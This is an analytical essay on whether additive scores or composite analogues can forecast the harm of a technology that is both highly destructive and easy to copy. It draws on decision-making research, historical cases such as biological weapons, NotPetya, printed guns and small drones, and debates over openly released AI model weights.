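The two findings may be consistent. The companies and products differ, and interactions may be more common when several changes affect the same purchase. With enough users, even a tiny interaction can be statistically significant, so many of the significant interactions may hardly matter. The two teams also had different purposes. Microsoft wanted to know whether interactions would change its decisions about which features to release, and those decisions usually depend only on whether a feature helps or harms. Abbasi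 and colleagues were concerned with scientists who want an accurate estimate of a feature's effect. A forecaster estimating how much harm a technology will do has needs closer to the scientists'.

The typical online test also changes something small, such as the order of search results or the design of an advertisement, and most such changes probably have little effect on most measures of user behaviour. If Li and colleagues' pattern also holds for websites, these tests resemble the pairs in which neither factor had much effect on its own, where interactions were extremely rare. Online tests are a poor guide to pairs of attributes that each have very large effects.

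Companies also try to keep the most obvious interactions out of their experiments. Microsoft gives the example of one test that turns an advertisement's text red and another that turns its background red. Each change might be harmless alone, but users who get both can't read the advertisement. A company that expects such a problem can assign the two tests to separate groups of users. *Multi-Experiment Analysis* (2026) calls these cases collisions and distinguishes them from ordinary interactions, most of which it describes as small, based on recent studies. Published counts of interactions mostly cover combinations that companies considered safe enough to run. Abbasi and colleagues describe the same selection at large platforms, where engineers use their knowledge of each feature to decide which tests a user can experience together.

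## Additive scores against models with interactions

A defender of composite analogues can accept that interactions exist and still argue that ignoring them makes forecasts only slightly less accurate. Psychologists have tested this since the 1950s on judgements about patients, students and firms, and simple sums have done very well. But those tests measured accuracy across many ordinary cases, while a technology forecaster needs to be right about one unusual case.

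### Simple sums against expert judgement

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared several ways of combining the same information. Regression chooses the weight on each item that best fits past cases. A simpler model puts every item on the same scale and adds them up with equal weights. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan also tried random weights, keeping only the direction of each item's effect, and built 10,000 such models for every data set. The table shows the correlation between each method's predictions and the outcomes, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none.

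| Outcome predicted | Average judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis in 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades of 90 students | 0.33 and 0.37 (two groups of judges) | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of 111 students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Even random weights did better than the average judge. Equal weights beat regression in both groups of students, because regression estimates its weights poorly from few cases. Dawes says regression needs 15 or 20 cases per item of information to predict new cases better than equal weights do. By that rule, a forecaster who scores technologies on six attributes would need 90 to 120 past technologies to justify anything more elaborate than equal weights.

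The judges may have been unusually weak. The 0.19 in the last row is based on only 23 of the 111 students, and Karelaia and Hogarth's *Determinants of linear judgment*, which pooled 259 judgement tasks from 78 papers, found fairly high achievement on average. But how well sums match the truth matters more here than how they compare with judges, and Dawes describes an experiment designed so that the truth contained only interactions.

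The experimenters drew ellipses and gave each a value of ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k were scores for its size, elongation and greyness. People guessed the values and learned the right answer after each guess. Their guesses had an average correlation of 0.84 with the true values, and an equally weighted sum of the three scores had a correlation of 0.97.

A sum can closely approximate a formula made of products. Suppose the three scores are unrelated and spread evenly between 0 and 1, which may not match the experiment's own scales. Raising i by 1 adds j + k to the value, and j + k averages 1. The best additive formula therefore gives every score a weight of 1 and subtracts 0.75 from the total. Its predictions correlate 0.96 with the true values, and its typical error is 0.14. But for an ellipse that scores 1 on everything, it predicts 2.25 when the true value is 3, an error about five times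 the typical one.

### Why sums work, and where they stop working

Dawes attributes the success of sums mainly to conditional monotonicity, which means that a higher score on one item always shifts the expected outcome in the same direction, whatever the other scores are, although the size of the shift may vary. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, adds that errors in measuring the inputs make the best prediction rule more nearly linear. If an outcome occurs only when two attributes both exceed a threshold, the true boundary between occurrence and non-occurrence has a sharp corner. A forecaster who measures the attributes imprecisely should use a more rounded boundary, which approaches a straight line as the errors grow.

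Dawes chose that example because it is the most non-linear rule that is still conditionally monotone. A simple sum approximates it well if the threshold is in the middle. When two unrelated attributes are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and both must exceed 0.5, the sum has a correlation of 0.71 with the outcome. If both must exceed 0.9, only one case in 100 qualifies and the correlation falls to 0.22. Sums are therefore much less reliable when an interaction appears only where both attributes are extreme, which is the situation that worries critics of composite analogues.

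The weights also matter more for technologies than for students. Dawes notes that 2X + Y and X + 2Y have a correlation of 0.80 when X and Y are uncorrelated, so a forecaster who swaps the weights loses little accuracy. He limits this point to inputs that are not negatively correlated. When X and Y have a correlation of −0.5, the two sums have a correlation of only 0.50, and at −0.8 they are uncorrelated. If the more destructive past technologies were harder to copy, as with nuclear weapons and software, a forecaster can't assume that equal weights are close enough.

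Dawes also thinks that people are much better at choosing and coding information than at combining it. In one study, 43 bank loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt and were right about 74 per cent of the time on average. Using only the ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities gave the right answer about 80 per cent of the time. Dawes counts this as the simplest possible linear model, but the ratio already captures an interaction between assets and liabilities. An additive score for technologies could capture an interaction in the same way, by including the product of destructive ceiling and ease of copying as an attribute.

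### Experts who said they read patterns

Many of the experts in these studies believed they were doing more than adding. The patients in the first row of the table had taken the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire that produces 11 scores. According to *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970), the psychologist Paul Meehl chose this task because clinicians thought the difference between psychotic and neurotic profiles was "highly configural", meaning that the significance of one score depends on the others. A formula that adds three of the scores and subtracts two had a correlation of 0.44 with the later diagnoses, compared with 0.39 for the best of the 29 clinicians.

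Goldberg also fitted a regression to each clinician's judgements, which gave an additive imitation of that clinician. The typical imitation was slightly more accurate than the typical clinician, at 0.31 against 0.28. Goldberg attributed this to clinicians being inconsistent when they are tired, bored or distracted, which the imitation never is. When he averaged the judgements of all 29 clinicians, so that much of the inconsistency cancelled out, the average reached 0.35 and its additive imitation 0.33. The clinicians apparently knew something about patterns that a sum could not express, but it added very little accuracy.

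Almost three decades later, Yoav Ganzach worked out what the clinicians knew that the additive formula missed. Goldberg had already tested 65 pattern rules that clinicians commonly used, and only one correlated significantly with what the formula left unexplained, no more than chance would produce. Ganzach (1998), in *Nonlinear Models in Decision Making*, instead looked for nonadditive patterns in the clinicians' judgements. One strong psychotic symptom was enough for a diagnosis of psychosis, so a patient with one very high and one low psychotic score was more likely to be psychotic than a patient with two moderate scores, although a sum with equal weights treats them identically.

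Ganzach added measures of this spread to the additive formula. Fitted to one set of patients and tested on another, the new formula raised the correlation from 0.44 to 0.46, and with the two sets swapped, from 0.41 to 0.45. This is a fair test, and it supports the claim that additive forecasts do nearly as well. The interactions were real, but including them explained only 2 to 3 percentage points more of the variation in diagnoses.

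Ganzach suspects that other fields have similar patterns. A professional footballer may succeed through one outstanding skill, whereas an obstacle-course runner is held back by their worst one. Total harm may depend mainly on the lower score, as in the obstacle course, because a technology that scores low on either attribute can do only limited damage. Time until regulation may depend more on the higher score, as in football, if governments react to whichever attribute alarms them most.

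Slovic (1968), in *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, shows that the apparent size of interactions depends on the measure used. Two stockbrokers rated 128 hypothetical companies described by 11 factors, such as dividend yield and the trend in profit margins, each at one of two levels. The factors' separate effects accounted for 72 per cent of the variance in one broker's ratings and 80 per cent in the other's, and interactions for only 7 and 5 per cent. But variance depends on the squares of the effects, which makes small effects look even smaller. Measured by how far they moved the average rating, interactions made up 27 per cent of the first broker's total effects and 19 per cent of the second's.

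The invented formula for total harm, 10a + 10b + 20ab, has the same feature. With one technology for each of the four combinations of a and b, the interaction accounts for 11 per cent of the variance in harm, but it contributes 20 of the 40 points of harm from the technology with both attributes.

Some of the brokers' interactions also reversed the effect of an attribute. One broker treated a high dividend as a good sign when profit margins were falling and a bad sign when they were rising, reasoning that a growing company should reinvest its money. This breaks conditional monotonicity, so Dawes's main argument for sums would not apply. However, Slovic measured the brokers' beliefs about imaginary companies and did not test whether the interactions would have helped them pick real stocks.

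### When extra terms are worth estimating

A model with interactions has more coefficients to estimate from the same data. With six attributes, an additive regression has 7 coefficients including the constant, and adding the product of every pair raises the number to 22. In ordinary regression, chance errors in the coefficients increase the average squared error of the predictions by the noise variance times the number of coefficients divided by the number of cases.

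| Past cases | Added error, additive model | Added error with all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 58% of noise variance | Cannot be estimated |
| 100 | 7% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 2.2% |

With 100 cases, the pairwise terms would have to explain extra variation equal to 15 per cent of the noise variance just to offset the error added by estimating them. In the studies of patients and students, noise was large, since even the best-fitting sums left more than half of the variation unexplained. Additive models therefore have an advantage in small, noisy data sets, but it shrinks as the number of cases grows.

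Flexible machine-learning methods don't require anyone to list the pairs, but they are still limited by the shortage of cases. A random forest, for example, averages the forecasts of many decision trees. Each tree sorts past cases into groups by successive yes-or-no questions about their attributes, then forecasts the average outcome of the group that the new case falls into. The forest can find interactions that nobody specified. But because its forecasts are averages of past outcomes, a random forest, like a composite, can never forecast more harm than the worst past case.

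Forecasts of new products are closer to the subject, and they have very few past cases to draw on. Goodwin and colleagues had 23 older products, which by Dawes's rule is enough to estimate a weight for one attribute but not quite enough for two. An equally weighted score would be safer if each attribute pushes adoption in only one direction. Yet they cite two studies in which forecasts from the most similar products beat linear regression. This is evidence against the case for additive scores in the field where it should matter most, although those forecasts could have been more accurate because single attributes had curved effects, without any interaction.

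Adoption could easily look additive among ordinary products and stop being additive for an unusual one. Suppose households buy an appliance only if they can afford it and have room for it, and the two conditions are unrelated. If 50 per cent of households meet each condition, 25 per cent buy. If 60 per cent meet each, 36 per cent buy, and adding the separate effects predicts 35 per cent, which is a negligible error.

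Suppose that 90 per cent of households can afford a cheap appliance and 10 per cent an expensive one, and that, independently, 90 per cent have room for a compact appliance and 10 per cent for a bulky one. Suppose also that all earlier appliances were cheap and bulky, expensive and compact, or expensive and bulky. The first two types each reach 9 per cent of households, and the third reaches 1 per cent. For a cheap, compact appliance, an additive regression forecasts 17 per cent and an equally weighted composite of the first two types forecasts 9 per cent, but the true figure is 81 per cent.

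### Accurate on average, wrong at the extreme

Most of the evidence for additive scores consists of correlations, which don't change if every forecast is halved. Critics complained that Dawes and Corrigan had ignored how much more harm some mistakes do than others. Dawes replied that most social decisions involve choosing the best of several options, such as which applicants to admit, and that correlation suits these decisions because it reflects rankings well. This is a good defence of additive scores for choosing students, but a government deciding how much to spend on containing a technology needs to know how much harm to expect as well as how the technology ranks.

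*The Utilization of Configural Indicators in Decision Making* gives an example of two forecasts that are right equally often but differ in how accurate their confidence is. One clue points to the right answer 70 per cent of the time. A second clue is useless alone, but it shows when to trust the first, which is right 90 per cent of the time if the second clue has one value and 50 per cent if it has the other. Someone who always follows the first clue is right 70 per cent of the time, and using both clues can't improve on that. But someone who ignores the second clue will always be 70 per cent confident, when the correct confidence is either 90 or 50 per cent.

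Good average accuracy can also conceal a large error in a single case. Suppose there have been 100 technologies:

| Technologies | Number | Harm | Additive forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither attribute | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Destructive only | 33 | 10 | 10 |
| Easy to copy only | 33 | 10 | 10 |
| Both | 1 | 40 | 20 |

The additive rule forecasts harm exactly for 99 of the 100 technologies, but forecasts only half of the true harm for the other one. Its average error is 0.2 points, its correlation with the outcomes is 0.94, and it ranks all 100 in the correct order. A forecaster who checked the rule on ten technologies chosen at random would have a 90 per cent chance of finding no error.

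The rule at least identifies the hundredth technology as the most harmful, which a composite of the other 99 can't do because its forecast can never exceed 10. Dawes's evidence concerns weighted sums of attributes, which can exceed anything in the record when a new case scores high on every attribute. The success of these sums is therefore evidence that composites work only if the outcome is linear and the composite matches the target.

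Accuracy at the extremes falls further below average accuracy when no technology in the record scores high on both attributes. Suppose harm follows the formula 10a + 10b + 20ab, and past technologies are spread evenly over all profiles whose two scores add up to at most 1. The best additive formula is then 14a + 14b − 1. Its correlation with actual harm is 0.97, the same as the simple sum achieved for the ellipses, and its typical error is 0.9 points. For a technology that scores 1 on both attributes, it gives 27 when the true figure is 40, an error about 15 times the typical one. A composite would do worse still, because no past technology in this record did more than 15 points of harm.

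## Past technologies that were both destructive and easy to copy

Some past technologies combined attributes that had previously existed separately, so a forecaster can check whether their outcomes fell outside the range of the earlier technologies. Of the four cases here, small armed drones did more damage than either technology they combined, and the worst known biological attack did less. Self-spreading malicious software and printed guns stayed within the range.

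A parent here is a case that has one of the two attributes without the other. No composite of two parents could have forecast an outcome outside the range of their own outcomes. Of the four cases, only biological weapons could be nearly as destructive as nuclear weapons. The other three are easy to copy but have much less destructive potential. They can show whether the attributes interact, but they can't serve as the missing donor for a technology that is both extremely destructive and extremely easy to copy.

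### Biological weapons

A state that has a disease agent can grow more of it cheaply, and a contagious agent keeps multiplying after its release. The closest match to biological weapons on destructiveness is nuclear weapons, and the closest on copying is natural epidemics. The atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima killed roughly 100,000 people. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) puts the toll of the 1918 influenza at more than 50 million. Averaging the two tolls equally gives about 25 million deaths, and averaging their logarithms gives about 2 million.

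Deliberate attacks have killed far fewer people. Japan's attacks on Chinese towns during the Second World War caused 330 casualties each on average, and one started a regional outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000. Estimates for Japan's whole campaign vary widely, and some run to hundreds of thousands, but even those are well below both averages. Millett and Snyder-Beattie also collected counts of other uses:

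| Who used the agent | Period | Incidents | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 1915–2000 | 18 uses or possible uses | About 30,000 in the worst outbreak |
| Terrorists | 1972–2014 | 42 | 5, all from the 2001 anthrax letters |
| Criminals | 1990–2015 | 24 | 1 |

Many of the incidents involving terrorists and criminals were hoaxes or threats.

Few states have held biological weapons. Cross and Carus, in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (2025), count about two dozen that have had organised programmes since 1900, with at most ten active at once, in the late 1970s. A composite that weighted nuclear weapons and software equally would forecast about 100 holders, because ten states have ever built nuclear weapons and all 193 members of the United Nations have software. Even the count of two dozen may overstate how many states had usable biological weapons. Most programmes had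 fewer than 100 staff and never had an effective weapon, and Cross and Carus know of only two states, the Soviet Union and the United States, that could spread agents on a large scale.

The toll is low partly because a contagious weapon can also harm its users. Amanda Koch, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, writes that the United States chose not to make weapons from contagious agents because it could not control their spread. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Understanding the Bioterrorist Threat*, Japan reportedly killed 1,700 of its own troops through mishaps while developing biological weapons, about the number of people harmed by five of its average attacks. Cross and Carus think that the uncontrolled spread of COVID-19 has probably made states even less willing to release a contagious agent on a large scale.

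The ease of copying biological weapons also gave the United States a reason to give them up. Cross (2021) writes that the biologist Matthew Meselson asked why the country would want to pioneer a way of making war so cheap that almost anyone could launch a deadly attack, when it already had megaton nuclear weapons. Henry Kissinger passed Meselson's reports to President Nixon, who ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969. Koch adds that public revulsion had grown and that the nuclear stockpile already gave the country more destructive power than it needed.

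Meselson's argument depends on an interaction between the two attributes. A high destructive ceiling makes a weapon attractive to a powerful state, but if the weapon is also cheap, that state has more to lose from its spread. A weapon with both attributes could therefore have fewer holders than one with only a high ceiling. No change of scale can remove this kind of reversal, although one government's decision is slim evidence that it occurs.

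The Soviet Union faced the same attributes and chose the opposite policy. In 1972 it signed the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons, but according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, it was then beginning a massive expansion of its own programme. That programme employed tens of thousands of people and lasted more than six decades. Koch writes that the Soviet Union evidently did pursue weapons based on contagious agents, so the difficulty of controlling such agents did not deter every government.

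### Self-spreading software

Before 2017, governments usually kept their hacking tools secret and aimed them at chosen targets. Computer worms, which copy themselves from machine to machine, spread freely but generally relied on cruder methods. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published code that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. According to The Washington Times (2018), the US National Security Agency had known of the flaw and hoarded it.

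Attackers used a leaked American tool in WannaCry in May 2017 and in NotPetya in June. The United States blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya, so by its account two governments had used the tool within about two months of its publication. The Washington Times mentions reports that the CIA had spent $100,000 trying to buy back stolen code. Unlike stolen uranium, stolen code can't be fully recovered, because the thief may keep a copy.

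According to estimates collected by Tom Johansmeyer for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, all the cyber attacks on Ukraine from 2013 to 2020 may have cost the country about $720 million, of which NotPetya accounted for up to $560 million. That would leave about $160 million for the other attacks over those eight years. NotPetya cost about $10 billion worldwide, about 60 times what the other attacks cost Ukraine.

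However, NotPetya did not cause more damage than earlier worms had. Johansmeyer puts the combined cost of WannaCry, NotPetya and Yaha, an outbreak of 2002 and 2003 that he attributes to India, at about $40 billion after inflation. Yaha accounted for half of that, 14 years before the American tool leaked. An equally weighted average of Yaha's $20 billion and the $160 million from the other attacks on Ukraine is about $10 billion, almost exactly NotPetya's estimated cost. This is partly luck, because a forecaster could have chosen a less damaging worm. But nothing in this case suggests that combining a state's tool with free copying caused more damage than free copying had already caused.

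The loss estimates are rough. Johansmeyer could trace only $4.9 billion of NotPetya's estimated $10 billion in losses to named victims, and he assumed that companies which reported no losses had suffered little. Estimates of where the damage occurred also differ. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) cites the security firm ESET as saying that 80 per cent of the damage was in Ukraine, but Johansmeyer's figures imply about 6 per cent. He cites ESET as saying that Ukraine had 75 per cent of the infections. The 80 and 6 per cent figures could both be roughly right if ESET was counting infected computers, since a single multinational company could lose more money than thousands of small Ukrainian firms.

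Defenders can copy a software patch as easily as attackers can copy a worm, but installing the patch takes time and attention, while the worm spreads without either. eWeek notes that Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw in March 2017, before either outbreak, but not every organisation had installed it. A researcher also slowed WannaCry within hours by registering a web address that the program checked before it spread, a faster defence than any available against a warhead or an epidemic.

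Harm to the attacker was a much weaker restraint on cyberattacks than on biological weapons. NotPetya infected Russian companies, including the oil producer Rosneft. Johansmeyer estimates Russia's losses at $245 million, about 2.5 per cent of the total from the attack, and argues that this was too little to change Russian strategy. The estimate rests on a chain of assumptions, including a factor of 20 per cent that he admits is arbitrary. But even when he tripled it, the loss was only about 0.05 per cent of Russia's national income.

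Johansmeyer concludes that the world easily absorbed NotPetya, and compares national losses with a proposed threshold for a severe event of 0.2 to 2 per cent of national income. Russia's losses were far below that threshold, but Ukraine's may have reached it. Ukraine's national income in 2017 was about $112 billion, so a loss of $560 million would be 0.5 per cent. Still, the damage was mostly financial, and victims could rebuild their systems. NotPetya was almost free to copy but could do only limited damage, so it is weak evidence about technologies that could do far more.

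### Guns made from shared files

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a group based in Texas, published the design file for a plastic pistol that anyone with a suitable 3D printer could make. People downloaded it about 100,000 times in two days before the US State Department told the group to withdraw it, and copies stayed online elsewhere. The printable pistol combines attributes of factory-made guns, which are deadly but cost money to make and pass through licensed dealers in many countries, and ordinary digital files, which are harmless and free to copy. Averaging the two would suggest a weapon that spreads moderately fast.

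The guns did not spread as fast as the files. People could copy the files for free, but each gun still required a printer, hours of work and ammunition, and more durable designs also needed metal parts. Factory-made guns were also easy to get in many places. The Small Arms Survey, a research project in Geneva, estimated that civilians held about 857 million firearms in 2017. If each of the 100,000 downloads had led to a working gun, that total would have grown by about 0.01 per cent.

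The effect is probably larger where guns are scarce. Resistance fighters in Myanmar, for example, used printed guns after the 2021 military coup. Nobody has a reliable worldwide count of deaths from printed guns, partly because police statistics often group them with guns assembled from kits. But there is no sign that printed guns have come close to killing as many people as factory-made ones, so the outcome lies near the lower end of the parents' range.

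Copying cost refers to a working instance, which for printed guns means the gun rather than the design file. The file would have scored at the extreme of the scale, while the gun belonged much nearer the middle. A forecaster who scored the file would therefore have mistaken printed guns for a missing-corner case.

### Small armed drones

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, both sides fitted explosives to small drones that a pilot steers by video. This gave them an accurate weapon at consumer-electronics prices. A hobby drone costs a few hundred dollars, while a guided anti-tank missile, which is also accurate, can cost $100,000 or more.

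A forecast based on any composite of guided missiles and hobby drones would have given small attack drones a modest role in the war in Ukraine, because guided missiles had caused only a small share of losses in earlier wars and hobby drones almost none. Their actual role was far larger. Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025, up from about 1.5 million the year before. In January 2026 President Zelensky said that Ukrainian drones had hit about 820,000 targets in 2025, counting only hits confirmed on video, and that they accounted for more than 80 per cent of the enemy targets destroyed. These are one side's figures, but outside estimates are also high. The Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated in early 2025 that small drones caused 60 to 70 per cent of the damage to Russian equipment.

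Accuracy and quantity probably multiply, because the number of hits equals the number of drones launched times the share that reach a target. Making drones a little more accurate is therefore worth far more when an army has millions of them than when it has a few thousand. The same institute estimated that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets. If one in five succeeds and each drone costs $500, a hit costs $2,500. A $100,000 missile would cost 40 times as much per hit even if it never missed.

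Other causes may have contributed to the role of small drones in Ukraine. Ukraine was short of artillery shells, the front lines moved slowly, and governments paid for mass production. A forecaster could not have predicted these conditions from the drones' attributes, and small drones might have played a smaller role in a different war. Each drone also usually kills at most a few people, so their harm comes from being used in large numbers.

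Defences spread almost as quickly as the drones. Both armies jammed radio signals, hung nets over roads and sent up cheap drones to intercept enemy ones. Attackers then adopted drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming does not affect, and the other side copied those too. Each defence reduced the share of drones that got through, but neither army stopped the other from using them in very large numbers. Unlike a software patch, a defence against drones has to be physically present everywhere an army wants to protect.

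### What four remembered cases can show

Two of the four outcomes fell outside the range of their parents, one above and one below. Even if the four cases were a random sample of technologies that combined two attributes, this result would be consistent with a true rate of such outcomes anywhere from about 7 to 93 per cent.

The four cases here are not a random sample. All are well known because somebody feared them, and people remember dramatic or frightening combinations but forget those that produced nothing unusual. Suppose that 10 of 100 combinations went beyond their parents, and that people remember 8 of those 10 but only 9 of the other 90. Then 8 of the 17 remembered cases, or 47 per cent, would have gone beyond their parents, although the true rate was 10 per cent. A proper test would list combinations before looking at their outcomes, and would include little-known failures.

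A selection effect also works in the opposite direction. If a technology with this combination of attributes destroyed the society that created it, nobody would be left to record the disaster, so the absence of such disasters from history is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

The historical record also has errors in both directions, especially for biological weapons. *What do we really know about the history of biological weapons use* (2015) summarises a review by Carus, who found that many reported attacks never happened, but that illicit use was more common than many people realise and had limited effects. The number of programmes is also uncertain. The historical reviews that Millett and Snyder-Beattie used cover 11 states, while Cross and Carus count two dozen. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* describes the use of biological agents by Rhodesia and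 South Africa as alleged, while Cross and Carus treat it as established.

Technologies that are easy to copy may also be easier to hide, which would bias their records. Cross and Carus point out that biological weapons research is almost indistinguishable from civilian science, whereas nuclear tests are visible. Much is known about Taiwan's secret nuclear weapons programme, but almost nothing about the biological weapons programme it may have had. During the Second World War, the Allies overestimated Germany's biological capabilities and knew almost nothing about the extent of Japan's. American intelligence later grossly underestimated the Soviet programme. A count of holders is therefore probably more complete for nuclear weapons than for biological ones.

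States' restraint may also be due more to politics than to the weapons' attributes. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* describes a clear trend away from biological weapons among large states after the 1972 Convention, and notes that international norms are a key proposed cause. Cross and Carus argue instead that these weapons had little military use, so states gave up little by banning them.

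The timing gives some support to Cross and Carus, who count a peak of ten active programmes in the late 1970s, after the Convention had come into force. But their main evidence that the weapons had low military value is that states rarely used them, and a strong taboo would also have made use rare. Telling the two explanations apart would require a period in which the weapons had little military value and there was no taboo, or the reverse.

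The contrast between the American and Soviet programmes is better evidence that politics matters, because the two governments were considering the same kind of weapon at about the same time. The weapon's attributes can't explain why one government closed its programme and the other expanded its own. If one technology can have such different outcomes, a forecaster who enters "biological weapons" as one donor with one outcome hides much of the uncertainty.

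### How far biological agents fill the missing corner

Of the four cases, biological agents come closest to the missing donor, which would be both extremely destructive and extremely easy to copy, but how close depends on whether the forecaster scores the organism or a working weapon. The organism is very easy to copy, but a working weapon is harder because it also requires a way of delivering the agent, trained staff and an organisation that can keep both going. Some small programmes had the organism but never produced an effective weapon.

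This choice greatly changes the forecast. Suppose that nuclear weapons and software keep their earlier scores of (1, 0) and (0, 1), and that biological weapons score 1 on destructive ceiling. The table shows the composite closest to a technology that scores 1 on both attributes, if both are equally important. The outcome is the number of states that ever hold the technology, using 10 for nuclear weapons, 193 for software and 24 for biological weapons.

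| Ease of copying, biological weapons | Weight on biological weapons | Weight on software | Forecast number of states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (score the organism) | 1.00 | 0 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 58 |
| 0.2 (closer to a working weapon) | 0.61 | 0.39 | 90 |
| No biological donor | – | 0.50 | About 100 |

The last row gives the remaining half of the weight to nuclear weapons. If the forecaster scores the organism, the biological donor receives all the weight and lowers the forecast by three-quarters. Critics of composites expect a donor that is both destructive and easy to copy to raise the forecast, because they think that combination spreads more widely than an average suggests.

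The record provides even less guidance on total harm. None of the 18 uses or possible uses by states led to a global epidemic. But if each had carried an independent 15 per cent chance of causing one, the chance of seeing none in 18 would still be about 5 per cent, so the history can't rule out a risk that high per use. Most programmes worked with agents that were not contagious, so fewer than 18 cases are relevant. If only six involved a contagious agent, a risk of 39 per cent per use could not be ruled out by the same reasoning.

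Users of contagious agents can't easily protect themselves, a danger that a score based only on destructiveness and ease of copying leaves out. This danger may explain much of the restraint, and it would not carry over to a new technology whose users could choose its targets and stay safe. A forecaster could score danger to the user as a third attribute, but biological weapons would then score high and the new technology might score low, so the composite would again lack a donor with the right profile.

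## Artificial intelligence as both destructive and easy to copy

By December 2026 anyone could download AI models about as capable as the best private models of a few months earlier, so AI is easy to copy in at least one sense. How much harm a single use of such a model could do is much less certain and still in dispute. Many people who compare AI with nuclear weapons argue from one of these attributes at a time, and only some argue that the combination is worse than the two separately.

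A trained AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called weights. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others offer closed models, keeping the weights private and letting customers send requests to the company's computers.

### Who argues from the combination

The best-known version of the claim comes from Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI. *AI can’t be slowed down, Hinton says* (Balakrishnan and McIntyre, 2024) reports that he told a conference in Toronto that open-sourcing big models is "like being able to buy nuclear weapons at Radio Shack", an electronics chain. He argued that bad actors could then retrain the models for harmful purposes.

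Hinton's comparison combines the maximum harm of nuclear weapons with the ease of copying another technology, without averaging the two. No shop has ever sold nuclear weapons, so he has to imagine the missing donor, a technology with both attributes. If the outcome is the number of deaths, his claim relies on an interaction between the attributes, because easy purchase matters far more for warheads than for radios. But he needs to assume only that total harm is harm per use times the number of users, and that interaction disappears if harm is measured in logarithms.

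Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig makes a stronger claim. Supporters of open models often say that public access to program code has made software more secure. In Transformer's *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*, he calls this argument fallacious, because nobody tried to prevent nuclear annihilation that way. On his view, openness makes a technology safer when its destructive potential is low and more dangerous when it is high, so the interaction between the two would reverse the effect of openness. Lessig thought the models of the time were unlikely to pose a significant risk, and his nuclear example doesn't show how destructive a technology must be before openness starts to do harm.

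Academic work mostly treats the attributes separately. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. These works often justify the comparison by the size of the possible harm. They also list differences, including that AI is intangible software, that private companies lead its development, and that monitoring it is very difficult. In effect, they rate AI as similar to nuclear weapons in how much destruction it could cause and different in how easily it can be copied, but these separate comparisons don't show how the two attributes would act together. Hatz groups the works by the policy problem they address, so the review doesn't count how many rely on an interaction.

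Hatz also finds that the analogy is often useful for purposes that don't require a close resemblance. Some authors borrow concepts such as deterrence, some look for policies that failed, and some cite the bold proposals of the 1940s to make equally bold proposals for AI respectable. The objection to composites doesn't apply to these uses, because none of them involves forecasting an outcome by averaging.

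*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) compares AI with nuclear technology for its worst risks, with the Industrial Revolution for its economic effects, and with personal computers, the internet and mobile phones for how it spreads. The paper keeps these comparisons separate instead of averaging them. Makrehchi expects AI's typical effects to be governable, like those of earlier technologies, but thinks its extreme risks might not be. A forecaster could likewise choose different donors for different outcomes.

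Makrehchi's argument relies partly on the combination of the two attributes. Nuclear danger led governments to sign treaties, but the paper warns that treaties may be too slow for a technology that spreads as fast as software. How much a technology's destructive potential leads to control would then depend on how easily it spreads. The paper also lists seven historical upheavals, including the printing press, nuclear weapons and the internet, and notes that societies eventually absorbed them. Nuclear weapons are the only technology with catastrophic potential, and they are not one of the two that made copying or communication very cheap, so no technology on the list has both attributes.

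Critics of the nuclear comparison mostly accept that AI is easy to copy. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) gives three reasons for rejecting the comparison, each concerning a single attribute. First, AI has many more uses than nuclear technology. Second, no input to AI is as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium. Third, even a crude nuclear weapon changes a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance, although the article allows that a future superintelligence might give its creator a sudden and lasting advantage.

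*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the most developed case against the comparison. For accidents, they think nuclear power is a better analogy than nuclear weapons. Countries raced to build weapons, but there was no equivalent race to build power stations, because the consequences of poor safety fell mainly on the country that allowed it. They argue that the main defences against deliberate misuse lie outside the model, such as email filters that catch fraudulent messages whoever wrote them.

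This position gives AI a high score for ease of copying and a lower score for destructive ceiling. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI because it involves classified capabilities and needs separate analysis. That exclusion matters for a forecast of total harm because military systems may have the highest destructive ceiling.

| | Destructive ceiling | Ease of copying | Main basis of the argument |
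|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | High | High once weights are public | The combination |
| Lessig | Possibly high in future models | High if weights are public | The combination, with a reversal |
| Makrehchi | High in the worst cases | High | Partly the combination |
| AI Frontiers | Uncertain | High | Separate attributes |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Limited by outside defences | High | Mainly the ceiling |

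### What counts as a copy

Making another working instance of an AI model could mean copying its weights, running it, or training an equally good model from scratch, and these differ enormously in cost.

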